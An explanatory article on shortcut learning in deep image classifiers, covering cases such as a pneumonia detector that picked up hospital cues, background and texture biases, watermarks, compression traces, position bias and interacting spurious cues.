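# Shortcut learning in deep image classifiers, and what it does to generalisation and to continual training

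## What a shortcut is and why an ordinary test set does not show it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to predict labels from cues that merely accompany those labels in its training data. It is common in deep image classifiers, the many-layered neural networks that sort pictures into categories. A network that has seen cows mostly on pasture may learn to treat grass as the sign of a cow. It will then label most new cow photographs correctly but miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such failures and defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. Better networks have not removed the problem, which *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes as a frequent fault of deep visual classifiers.

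### A pneumonia detector and its hospitals

Chest X-rays are a well-documented case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pneumonia case above a randomly chosen image without pneumonia, where random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on radiographs from a hospital network in Indiana.

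Much of the difference came from how often each hospital's radiographs were labelled as pneumonia, which was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs show, has an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. Knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank images from the same hospital, and there the network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

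Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and with 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only the pneumonia rate at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so chance may explain part of the fall from 0.732 to 0.641, but not the gap between 0.899 and 0.641.

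A second network, trained to identify the hospital instead of the disease, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heat maps, which mark the regions that most influence a decision, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. The network could also identify the hospital with near certainty from most individual regions of an image. These results are only indirect evidence that the pneumonia detector learned the token, though later writers, including Geirhos and colleagues, describe it as if it had.

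### What training minimises

In supervised classification, people supply images with their correct labels. The network has many adjustable numbers called weights (almost seven million in the pneumonia detector). It uses them to compute a probability for each possible label y from an image x, and training adjusts the weights until the probabilities agree with the labels. The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a confident mistake that leaves the correct label a probability of only 0.01.

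Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples. The name for this is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss formula contains images, labels and weights, but no term for which part of the image the network should use, such as the lungs or the animal. Two networks that give the same probabilities to the training labels therefore have the same loss, even if they use different parts of the image.

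A classifier of this kind is discriminative. It models p(y | x), the probability of the label given the image, so it needs only enough information to tell the classes apart. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), the probability of the image given the label. It estimates how probable an image would be if it were a picture of a cow, and how probable if it were a picture of a camel. It then uses Bayes' rule to pick the label for which p(x | y) times p(y), the label's overall frequency, is largest. Neural-network classification has been mainly discriminative since 2012. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, propose generative classifiers as a remedy for shortcut learning because they have to account for the whole image.

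### Two kinds of test

Developers test a trained network on images it has not seen, usually a random sample set aside from their labelled images. The training and test images then come from the same distribution, meaning the same mixture of places, cameras and photographers' habits. Statisticians call such a test i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses images from a different mixture.

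*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that the shuffling is a choice. The NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST, the popular benchmark derived from them, has similar mixes of writers in its training and test sets. This makes the two sets more alike, but it discards the evidence about which features stay the same from one writer to the next.

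Error rates on the two kinds of test can differ widely. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network to identify animals in pictures from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of the pictures that the same cameras took on other days, and 41.04% of those taken at nine new locations in the same region, with much the same mix of species. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. The scenery behind the animal therefore explains at most part of the gap. The crops still show the lighting and the look of the particular camera.

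### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example in which the cause of the failure is easy to see. They trained a small fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel, to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures accurately when they had the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted category, because it had learned to sort by location. A convolutional network could not have learned this rule, because its design keeps it from using location in that way.

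Their general scheme sorts all decision rules into four nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, even useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture has a white pixel, which all of these pictures do. The second contains the rules that label the training pictures correctly. Some of these, such as a lookup table of the training set, fail on any new picture. The third contains the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. For the stars and moons there are at least three: judging by shape, judging by location, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. The innermost set contains the intended solution, here judging by shape, which keeps working when the objects change place or size. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but is not the intended solution.

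An i.i.d. test cannot separate the three rules, however many pictures it contains, because all three give the same answer on every picture. An o.o.d. test can, if it changes the right property. Randomising the objects' size defeats only the pixel-count rule, and randomising their position defeats only the location rule. Training did not malfunction. The people who posed the problem preferred shape, but that preference was not part of the problem itself. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the argument by members of the same team, stresses that location and shape were both valid solutions to the problem as posed.

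The scheme also distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting, and newcomers often confuse the two. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of individual training examples, and it then does badly on new examples from the same source. An ordinary test set is designed to catch this. A network that relies on a shortcut still does well on such a test set, because the cue is present in the new examples too. Zech and colleagues made the same point about their pneumonia detector. They had stopped training when results on held-out patients stopped improving, which is a standard guard against overfitting, and they reported every score on patients the network had never seen. More data from the same two hospitals would not have removed the hospital cue.

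### Cows, camels and a 95% cue

A core feature, such as an animal's shape, defines the class in the intended task, so it still predicts the label when conditions change. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. Examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label form the majority group, and those where it disagrees form the minority group.

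The standard example of a shortcut is a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which a network sees cows in green pastures and camels in deserts and learns to classify the landscape instead of the animal. It was based on a demonstration by Beery and colleagues, in which a commercial labelling service recognised a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence but did not find the cow in a beach scene. The demonstration used only a few photographs and was not an experiment.

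Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, half of cows and half of camels, and the background matches the label in 95% of them. There are 4,750 cows on grass, 4,750 camels on sand, 250 cows on sand and 250 camels on grass. A random fifth of the images, kept for testing, will contain about 1,900 with the matching background and 100 without it. Now compare a classifier that uses only the background with one that uses only the animal's shape. Because shape is harder to make out, the second classifier is right 90% of the time in each of these four groups.

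| Test images | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. test (95% majority, 5% minority) | 95% | 90% |
| Majority group only | 100% | 90% |
| Minority group only | 0% | 90% |
| Balanced set (half majority, half minority) | 50% | 90% |

Someone who keeps whichever model scores higher on held-out data will keep the background rule. With 2,000 test images, a gap of five percentage points is about six times its standard error (assuming the two rules make their mistakes independently), so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. A larger test set of the same kind would only make the wrong choice more certain. Developers normally choose between models by their held-out scores. Li and colleagues did so deliberately in their experiments because, they argued, nobody can realistically know in advance which shift a model will meet.

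A classifier that weighs both cues perfectly still gives the same answers as the background rule. Shape evidence is right in 90% of images and background evidence in 95%. If the two err independently, then for a cow on sand whose shape the classifier reads correctly, the odds of camel against cow are 0.10 × 0.95 to 0.90 × 0.05, or about 68% to 32%. The best guess, for data like the training data, is "camel". The classifier will therefore follow the background whenever the cues conflict, which is a correct solution to the ERM problem. The shape rule is the better choice only where the background agrees with the label in fewer than 90% of images.

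Average accuracy hides this failure because it weights each group by its share of the data. The background rule gets every minority image wrong but still scores 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature (here cow on grass, cow on sand, camel on grass and camel on sand). It is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule. To measure it, somebody has to know which feature to suspect and record it for every test image.

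Real networks show the same pattern in a milder form. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. An ERM-trained network had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but an accuracy of 60.0% on the worst group. They also tested a network on telling blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Few of the blond people in it are men (1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men). Average accuracy was 94.8%, and accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

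These networks classified at least 99.9% of every training group correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. According to Li and colleagues, such networks first fit the majority using the spurious feature and then overfit to the few remaining examples. A network can therefore classify the minority training examples correctly by memorising them, so high training accuracy on that group is no evidence that it has learned the core feature.

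In all these examples, the proportions of the groups may change between training and use, which is called subpopulation shift. In domain shift, the test images come from a source that was absent from training. For example, Camelyon17, a benchmark of microscope images of tissue, has training slides from three hospitals and test slides from a fourth. The spurious features there may be traces of how each laboratory stains and collects its samples. Researchers may not have a list of these features, so they cannot compute worst-group accuracy and instead measure accuracy at the new hospital.

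### Shortcuts depend on the task

Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the waterbirds. The water behind the bird is spurious if the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics, but if the task is to judge it by its habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's characteristics are spurious. The images and labels could be identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the training data alone which rule is the shortcut.

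They also distinguish two sources of spurious correlations. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so even a representative sample of images will contain that correlation. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of how the images were collected. Better sampling can remove the correlation with the signature, but not the one with water.

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes before proposing one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about choosing algorithms rather than classifying images, divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. Once the core part is known, the spurious part still carries information about the target during training but not in deployment. The cow-and-camel numbers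 can fit this definition, since the background helps wherever shape is uncertain. The stars-and-moons example does not fit it, because shape completely determines the label and location adds nothing once shape is known, yet the network used location.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) offers another definition, which requires an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues reject such conditions because a cue can accompany the label in every training image and still be spurious. In their definition, the task determines which features are relevant, a correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. This definition covers both the toy example and the animals, but it depends entirely on a person deciding which features are relevant.

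Researchers use different criteria for calling a correlation spurious. Statisticians use the term for a correlation that is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few machine-learning papers that apply this test. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it had no bearing on the task, because it failed on new data, because a human would not use it, or because relying on it would do harm. A correlation can be spurious by one of these criteria and not by another. Zech and colleagues raise the possibility of a network that detects a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Doctors everywhere use chest tubes, so the cue could work well at a new hospital. But it would not help in an emergency department, where the patients who most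 need the diagnosis have no tube yet. A test at a new site therefore exposes only those shortcuts whose cue differs at that site.

Knowing which set each image came from can narrow the choice without a full statement of the task. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two sets of photographs from different countries, one with 80% of its cows on green pasture and the other with 90%. The link between green and the label "cow" differs between the sets, which shows that it is unstable, while the link between a cow's shape and the label should stay the same. Pooling and shuffling the sets hides this difference, so a developer has to keep them separate to use it. Even then, it helps only against cues that vary between the available sources.

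Researchers described much of this before the word "shortcut" was in use, calling it dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary signals from the people around it. "Spurious correlation" is often used as a synonym for "shortcut", but it is useful to keep the two apart. A shortcut is a particular model's use of a spurious correlation in the data, so a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a given network never uses.

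### Training on a sequence of tasks

Everything so far assumes that the training data are all available at once. In continual learning, also called incremental learning, the data arrive as a sequence of tasks, and one model trains on each task in turn without free access to the earlier data. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) provides the usual division into settings. In class-incremental learning, new tasks bring new classes: the model may learn cats and dogs first and cows and horses later, and must finally tell all four apart, including cats from cows, which it never saw together. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the kind of input changes, for instance from indoor to outdoor lighting. In task-incremental learning, the model is always told which task an image belongs to. The central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting,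 the rapid loss of performance on earlier tasks as the weights adapt to later ones. A model needs both plasticity, the capacity to take in new knowledge and build on the old, and stability, the capacity to protect old knowledge from interference, but more of one tends to mean less of the other. *Brain-Inspired Domain-Incremental Adaptive Detection for Autonomous Driving* sorts methods into three families. Replay methods store some earlier examples, or generate imitations of them, and mix these into later training. Regularisation methods mostly add a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks, or for departing from the earlier model's outputs. Parameter-isolation methods reserve separate parts of the network for separate tasks, sometimes by adding new parts. All of these methods are usually compared with joint training, in which a model learns from the data of every task at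 once from the start. Cumulative training lies between continual and joint training, because a single model still learns the tasks in order but trains at each step on the full data of the new task and all earlier ones.

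## Listing the cues a dataset offers besides the object

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires a suspected cue, so work on a new dataset starts with a list of possible cues. Ordinary photographs contain many, such as the grass under a cow or a website's name stamped on the picture. Others are in fine pixel detail that people can't see. Experiments have shown that classifiers respond to all of these, but some of the experiments support much stronger conclusions than others.

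### Background

Backgrounds become cues because objects tend to appear in particular places. This happens even when no photographer frames the shot, as with camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Each camera photographs the same patch of ground every time. In the data that Beery and colleagues assembled (57,868 pictures from 20 cameras, with 15 classes of animal), each location has its own mix of species, so a particular rock or bush is evidence about which animal is in the picture.

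More pictures from familiar cameras did little to reduce errors at new ones. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped animals from each location, accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. They also estimated that a class needs about 500 training examples to reach a certain error rate at familiar cameras and 10,000 to reach it at new ones. The second estimate is rough because the fitted lines behind it explain only about a quarter of the variation between classes. Vegetation and species also change with the seasons, which made the test harder when the data was split at a single date, so they put odd days in the test set and even days in the training set.

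A new camera changes the scenery, lighting and device at once, so researchers have to move the object to isolate the effect of the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs in 1,000 classes that is the most popular benchmark for image classifiers. They grouped some of the classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect, then cut out the objects and pasted each one onto the background of another picture. In one version of the test set, the new background comes from a picture of the same class, and in another it comes from a class picked at random. Both versions have the same ragged edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

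ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network and the standard baseline in this field, scored 89.9% with backgrounds of the right class and 75.6% with random ones. This gap was 13 to 22 percentage points for the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Finer classes and larger training sets explained little of the difference between the two groups, and its cause remained unknown.

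Networks trained only on backgrounds still classified 40–50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing among nine classes. Some of that success doesn't come from the scenery, because erasing an object leaves a patch whose size is a clue to what was there. A network trained only on cut-out objects against black classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly. In another comparison, a network classified about 35% of the original pictures correctly but got the same objects wrong on random backgrounds. This figure also includes errors caused by cutting and pasting, so the gap between the two pasted versions is a better measure of how much the network relies on the background.

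Average gaps can hide severe individual cases. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background made the network label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. But the researchers searched for the worst backgrounds, so these numbers show how far a network can be misled, not how often this happens in use.

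Backgrounds can also mismatch an object to different degrees. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes into 1,137 scenes from which they had erased the original object. They ranked every pairing by the distance between the object's class and the scene's class in the final-layer weights of ten trained classifiers. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as this distance grew, losing 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers (which cut an image into patches and exchange information between them) and CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions. For a minority of scenes, more often human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance.

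The steady decline depends on how distance is measured. The curve had a different shape when Bersch and colleagues used WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. Their result therefore concerns classes that look alike to a classifier, which need not be the classes that people consider related. In their tests on the empty scenes, six representative models named the missing object in 13.3% of scenes on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. An image-generating network had filled the holes left by the removed objects. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such tools because a network trained on many images of insects on flowers may fill a hole in a flower with an insect. People supervised the filling in the newer study, which should have caught any visible objects added this way.

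### Texture, shape and colour

Texture is an awkward case because it belongs to the object, unlike cues that come from how the images were collected. A classifier that recognises elephants by their skin has learned a shortcut only if the task includes pictures where the skin is missing or misleading, such as drawings.

A network can classify many ImageNet pictures from texture and other small-scale detail alone. BagNets are modified ResNets that add up the evidence from small square patches, ignoring how the patches are arranged. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five guesses include the correct class for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

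Until 2018, the common view was that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this view in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first used silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did far worse than people. But the networks had never seen a line drawing in training, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar.

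They therefore used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with elephant skin. The pictures drew on 16 everyday categories, and people and networks had to name one category for each picture. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and three other networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

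The training data had a large part in this. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. The accuracy of the BagNet with 9-by-9 patches fell from 70.0% to 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures.

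For several years researchers treated the cue-conflict test as the standard way to measure such preferences. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several faults in it:

- The texture part of each picture also carried colour and fragments of shape, such as bits of outline.
- The algorithm spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. This favours texture in a network that adds up evidence from every location.
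- The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

A more basic objection is that a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without needing that cue on normal pictures. Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disturb the overall shape, then did the same with a 6-by-6 grid to disturb the shapes of parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose their answers from a list of written names. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

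| | Overall shape disturbed | Shapes of parts disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

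Shuffling the tiles leaves the texture intact, so it should hardly affect a network that relies on texture alone. But the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the 6-by-6 grid, which is good evidence that it relies heavily on shapes at the scale of an object's parts.

The evidence that texture matters little is weaker, because the alterations were not equally strong. In Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, a 6-by-6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture. Shuffling also adds straight edges between the tiles that natural photographs lack. Modern training often includes pictures with blocks cut out, so part of the improvement from 27.6% to 61.8% may come from training on similar damage. Burgert and colleagues also chose most of the test pictures because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high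 confidence, which favours pictures where several cues agree.

If a picture contains two cues and either is enough to classify it, removing one does not lower accuracy, even if the network would have followed that cue when the two conflicted. ResNet-50 can therefore keep 80% of its accuracy on smoothed pictures and still call the elephant-skinned cat an elephant. A conflict test is more informative when cues are expected to contradict each other in use, as with a familiar product in unfamiliar packaging, while a removal test is better when a cue is expected to be missing, as colour is in night-vision pictures.

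The dominant cue also changes with the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on medical and on satellite images and repeated the test. Removing colour hurt performance most on most of the medical datasets, and reducing texture hurt it far more on satellite images than on ordinary photographs. Fields and housing estates seen from above are recognisable largely by their texture, and colour is a diagnostic sign in some diseases, so neither result is evidence of shortcuts by itself. In microscope images, though, colour also varies with how a laboratory stains its samples. Converting the images to greyscale removes both sources of colour, so this test cannot show which of the two the network was using.

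### Watermarks and other added marks

Some cues have no connection with the object. Many of the training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class have Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or one of its employees. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, think this is because carton makers stamp the product photographs they put on the web. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has such a mark. ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

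To measure the effect, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a transparent watermark in the middle of every picture. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. It didn't need to copy a real factory's name, because the networks responded to the presence of the characters regardless of their meaning. ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Every model they tested got worse, by an average of 10.7 points.

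That fall is weaker evidence than it seems, because a watermark also covers part of the object. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" across all pictures rose by only 7.6 points while its accuracy fell by 26.7, so most of the newly misclassified pictures must have gone to other classes. The carton pictures are better evidence, because the watermark raised ResNet-50's accuracy on them by 40 points. Covering part of a carton could not do that, so ResNet-50 must have used the characters as a sign of cartons.

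CLIP models also gained 12 to 16 percentage points on cartons, although they learned from captioned web pictures rather than ImageNet's labels. Carton pictures also carry watermarks in LAION, one of the collections used to train CLIP models, which has up to two billion pictures. Each ImageNet class has only 50 validation pictures, so a gain of 12 points is six cartons. But every model improved, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

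Some of the other misclassified pictures may have gone to classes with the same problem. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped random characters onto 998 pictures and ran them through 20 ImageNet-trained networks. For each of a network's 1,000 outputs, they measured how well the score separated the stamped pictures from the clean ones. With Latin letters, the most responsive outputs were classes where writing is expected, such as "web site" and "book jacket". With Chinese characters, the response was much stronger and appeared in "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 outputs were sensitive to the characters. A score can shift without changing the final answer, so this count measures how widely the association has spread, not how many classes it causes mistakes in.

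Even a small mark can serve as a cue. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) added a dot to each training picture, with a colour that indicated the class. Accuracy on clean pictures was 75% when the network was trained without the dots and 28.5% when it was trained with them. This is an extreme case, because the dot predicted the label perfectly and real marks seldom do, but it shows that a network can make little use of most of a picture when a tiny part is enough to identify the class.

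### Position in the frame

Photographers tend to put their subject in the centre, a habit that researchers call capture bias. Researchers can study its effect in vision transformers because these networks receive position separately from image content. Designers add a set of numbers, called a position embedding, to each image patch to mark its place. The network has no other way to tell where a patch came from, so without the embeddings it receives an unordered collection of patches.

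Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, measured how much these embeddings contribute to a decision. Their measure extends SHAP, a method that estimates an input's influence by replacing it with typical values and recording how the output changes. For the position embeddings, they shuffled the embeddings among the patches. If φ_P is the influence of the embeddings and φ_I the influence of the image, the measure is

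Position-SHAP = φ_P / (φ_P + φ_I)

They checked the measure on small pictures that they had shrunk and placed in a corner of a larger frame. The corner was fixed for some classes and random for others. The measure was higher for the classes with a fixed corner, as it should be.

They then trained transformers on datasets whose images are framed differently. In EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, a river or motorway can be anywhere, and the networks did better without position embeddings. In Street View House Numbers (SVHN), where the task is to name the middle digit in a photograph of a house number and ignore its neighbours, accuracy collapsed without the embeddings. Results on three sets of ordinary photographs fell in between. Position is a core feature in SVHN because the task depends on it, whereas in the ordinary photographs it reflects at best a habit of photographers. All of these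 tests used pictures framed like the training pictures, so they show that transformers use position but don't measure how much worse the networks would do if the subject moved to the edge.

Convolutional networks can also recover some information about position because, as Bruintjes and van Gemert point out, their design hides location only imperfectly. The filters behave differently at the border of an image, and the steps that reduce its resolution are sensitive to small shifts.

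### Traces of the hospital and the camera

Other medical image classifiers have also relied on cues besides the disease, as the pneumonia detector did with the hospital. Li and colleagues cite COVID-19 diagnostic models for chest X-rays that became much worse once researchers removed cues such as hospital tags from the images. Bykov and colleagues mention skin-cancer detectors that responded to pen marks on the skin. People can see tags and pen marks, and can crop or paint over them. But removing the metal token would not have removed the hospital cue from the pneumonia data, because other regions of the images also identified the hospital.

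Ordinary photographs carry similar traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier can often identify the picture's compression level or the camera's manufacturer from those numbers alone. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it chose the correct one of six compression settings 37.3% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

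Their explanation is that different subjects go with different equipment. They examined about 40 million pictures from LAION that still had their camera settings attached. Football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because the photographer stands further away. Pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. In ImageNet, some classes have more strongly compressed files than others. This link is weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.047 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), compared with 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive to compression, although a comparison of two datasets cannot rule out other causes.

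In a controlled experiment, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings, then re-saved some of its pictures with that setting and the rest with random ones. The larger the share with the class's own setting, the better the trained ResNet-50 did on test pictures compressed in the same way. On the original test pictures, weak correlations between setting and class did no noticeable harm, but strong ones lowered accuracy. The network also became better at identifying the camera maker and aperture, although the researchers had not linked these to the classes. It had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general.

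To find out how much this matters at its natural strength, they classified each test picture by comparing it with labelled pictures, where either those of the right class or those of the wrong classes shared its compression setting. For the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, accuracy differed by 2.7 points between the two cases. The difference was 4.2 points in the same test with resized pictures, and 3.5 in a similar test with two types of camera. These effects are small compared with the background gaps, and would be larger only in a dataset where device and class are more closely correlated. This can easily happen in medical collections, if one clinic supplies most of the patients with a disease.

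Training on generated images does not avoid the problem. Stojnić and colleagues also trained networks on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as those trained on real photographs, probably because the generator had learned to imitate the traces of such processing in its own training images.

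### Several cues at once

Real datasets contain many of these cues together, which makes the results of any repair hard to interpret. The next section covers which cue a network will prefer.

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study pictures with two cues besides the car itself, the background and a second object beside the car. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. City cars usually appear in a street beside something like a fire hydrant, and country cars on a rural road beside something like a cow. Each cue agrees with the label in 95% of the training pictures, independently of the other. Both agree in 90.25%, only one disagrees in 9.5%, and both disagree in 0.25%.

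Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects that last, tiny group, so Li and colleagues also measured how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, and when only the second object is. They report that many methods for reducing one of these gaps widen the other, which they compare to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. Their ImageNet results are more mixed. Training on pictures with repainted textures, which should weaken texture as a cue, raised the watermark's gain on carton pictures from 40 points to 52, but the difference amounts to six pictures. Over all classes, the watermark did less damage to this network than to the ordinary one (17.3 points against 26.7).

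A widening gap need not mean that the network relies more on the remaining cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows this with a simplified model in which a linear classifier adds up evidence from one core feature and several independent cues. If a feature agrees with the label in a share u of the training examples, its weight in the decision is the log-odds

λ(u) = ln(u / (1 − u))

We can reuse the numbers from the cow-and-camel example. If the car's own shape is right in 90% of pictures, it has a weight of 2.197. If the background and the second object each agree with the label in 95%, each has a weight of 2.944. When a city car stands beside a fire hydrant on a country road and the classifier reads its shape correctly, the shape and the hydrant count for the correct label and the background counts against it. The margin is 2.197 − 2.944 + 2.944 = 2.197, so the classifier gives the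 right answer.

Suppose someone then retrains the classifier on pictures with the second object swapped at random, so that the object's weight falls to zero. The margin for the same car becomes 2.197 − 2.944, or about −0.75, and the answer is wrong. The background's weight has not changed, but the hydrant no longer cancels it out. For a city car with both cues against it, the margin improves from −3.69 to −0.75, but the answer is still wrong. The classifier gets every one of these cars right only when the background's weight is zero as well.

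Alavi proves that in this model the worst group's accuracy never falls as a developer neutralises more cues, but other groups' accuracy can. The theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy in simulations with the same kind of data, and deep networks showed the same pattern on synthetic and real images. The effect depends on how thoroughly the cue is neutralised, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred when the cue was randomised in just half of the training examples. A wider gap is therefore not sufficient evidence of amplified reliance, although these results don't prove that the networks in the UrbanCars experiments worked this way.

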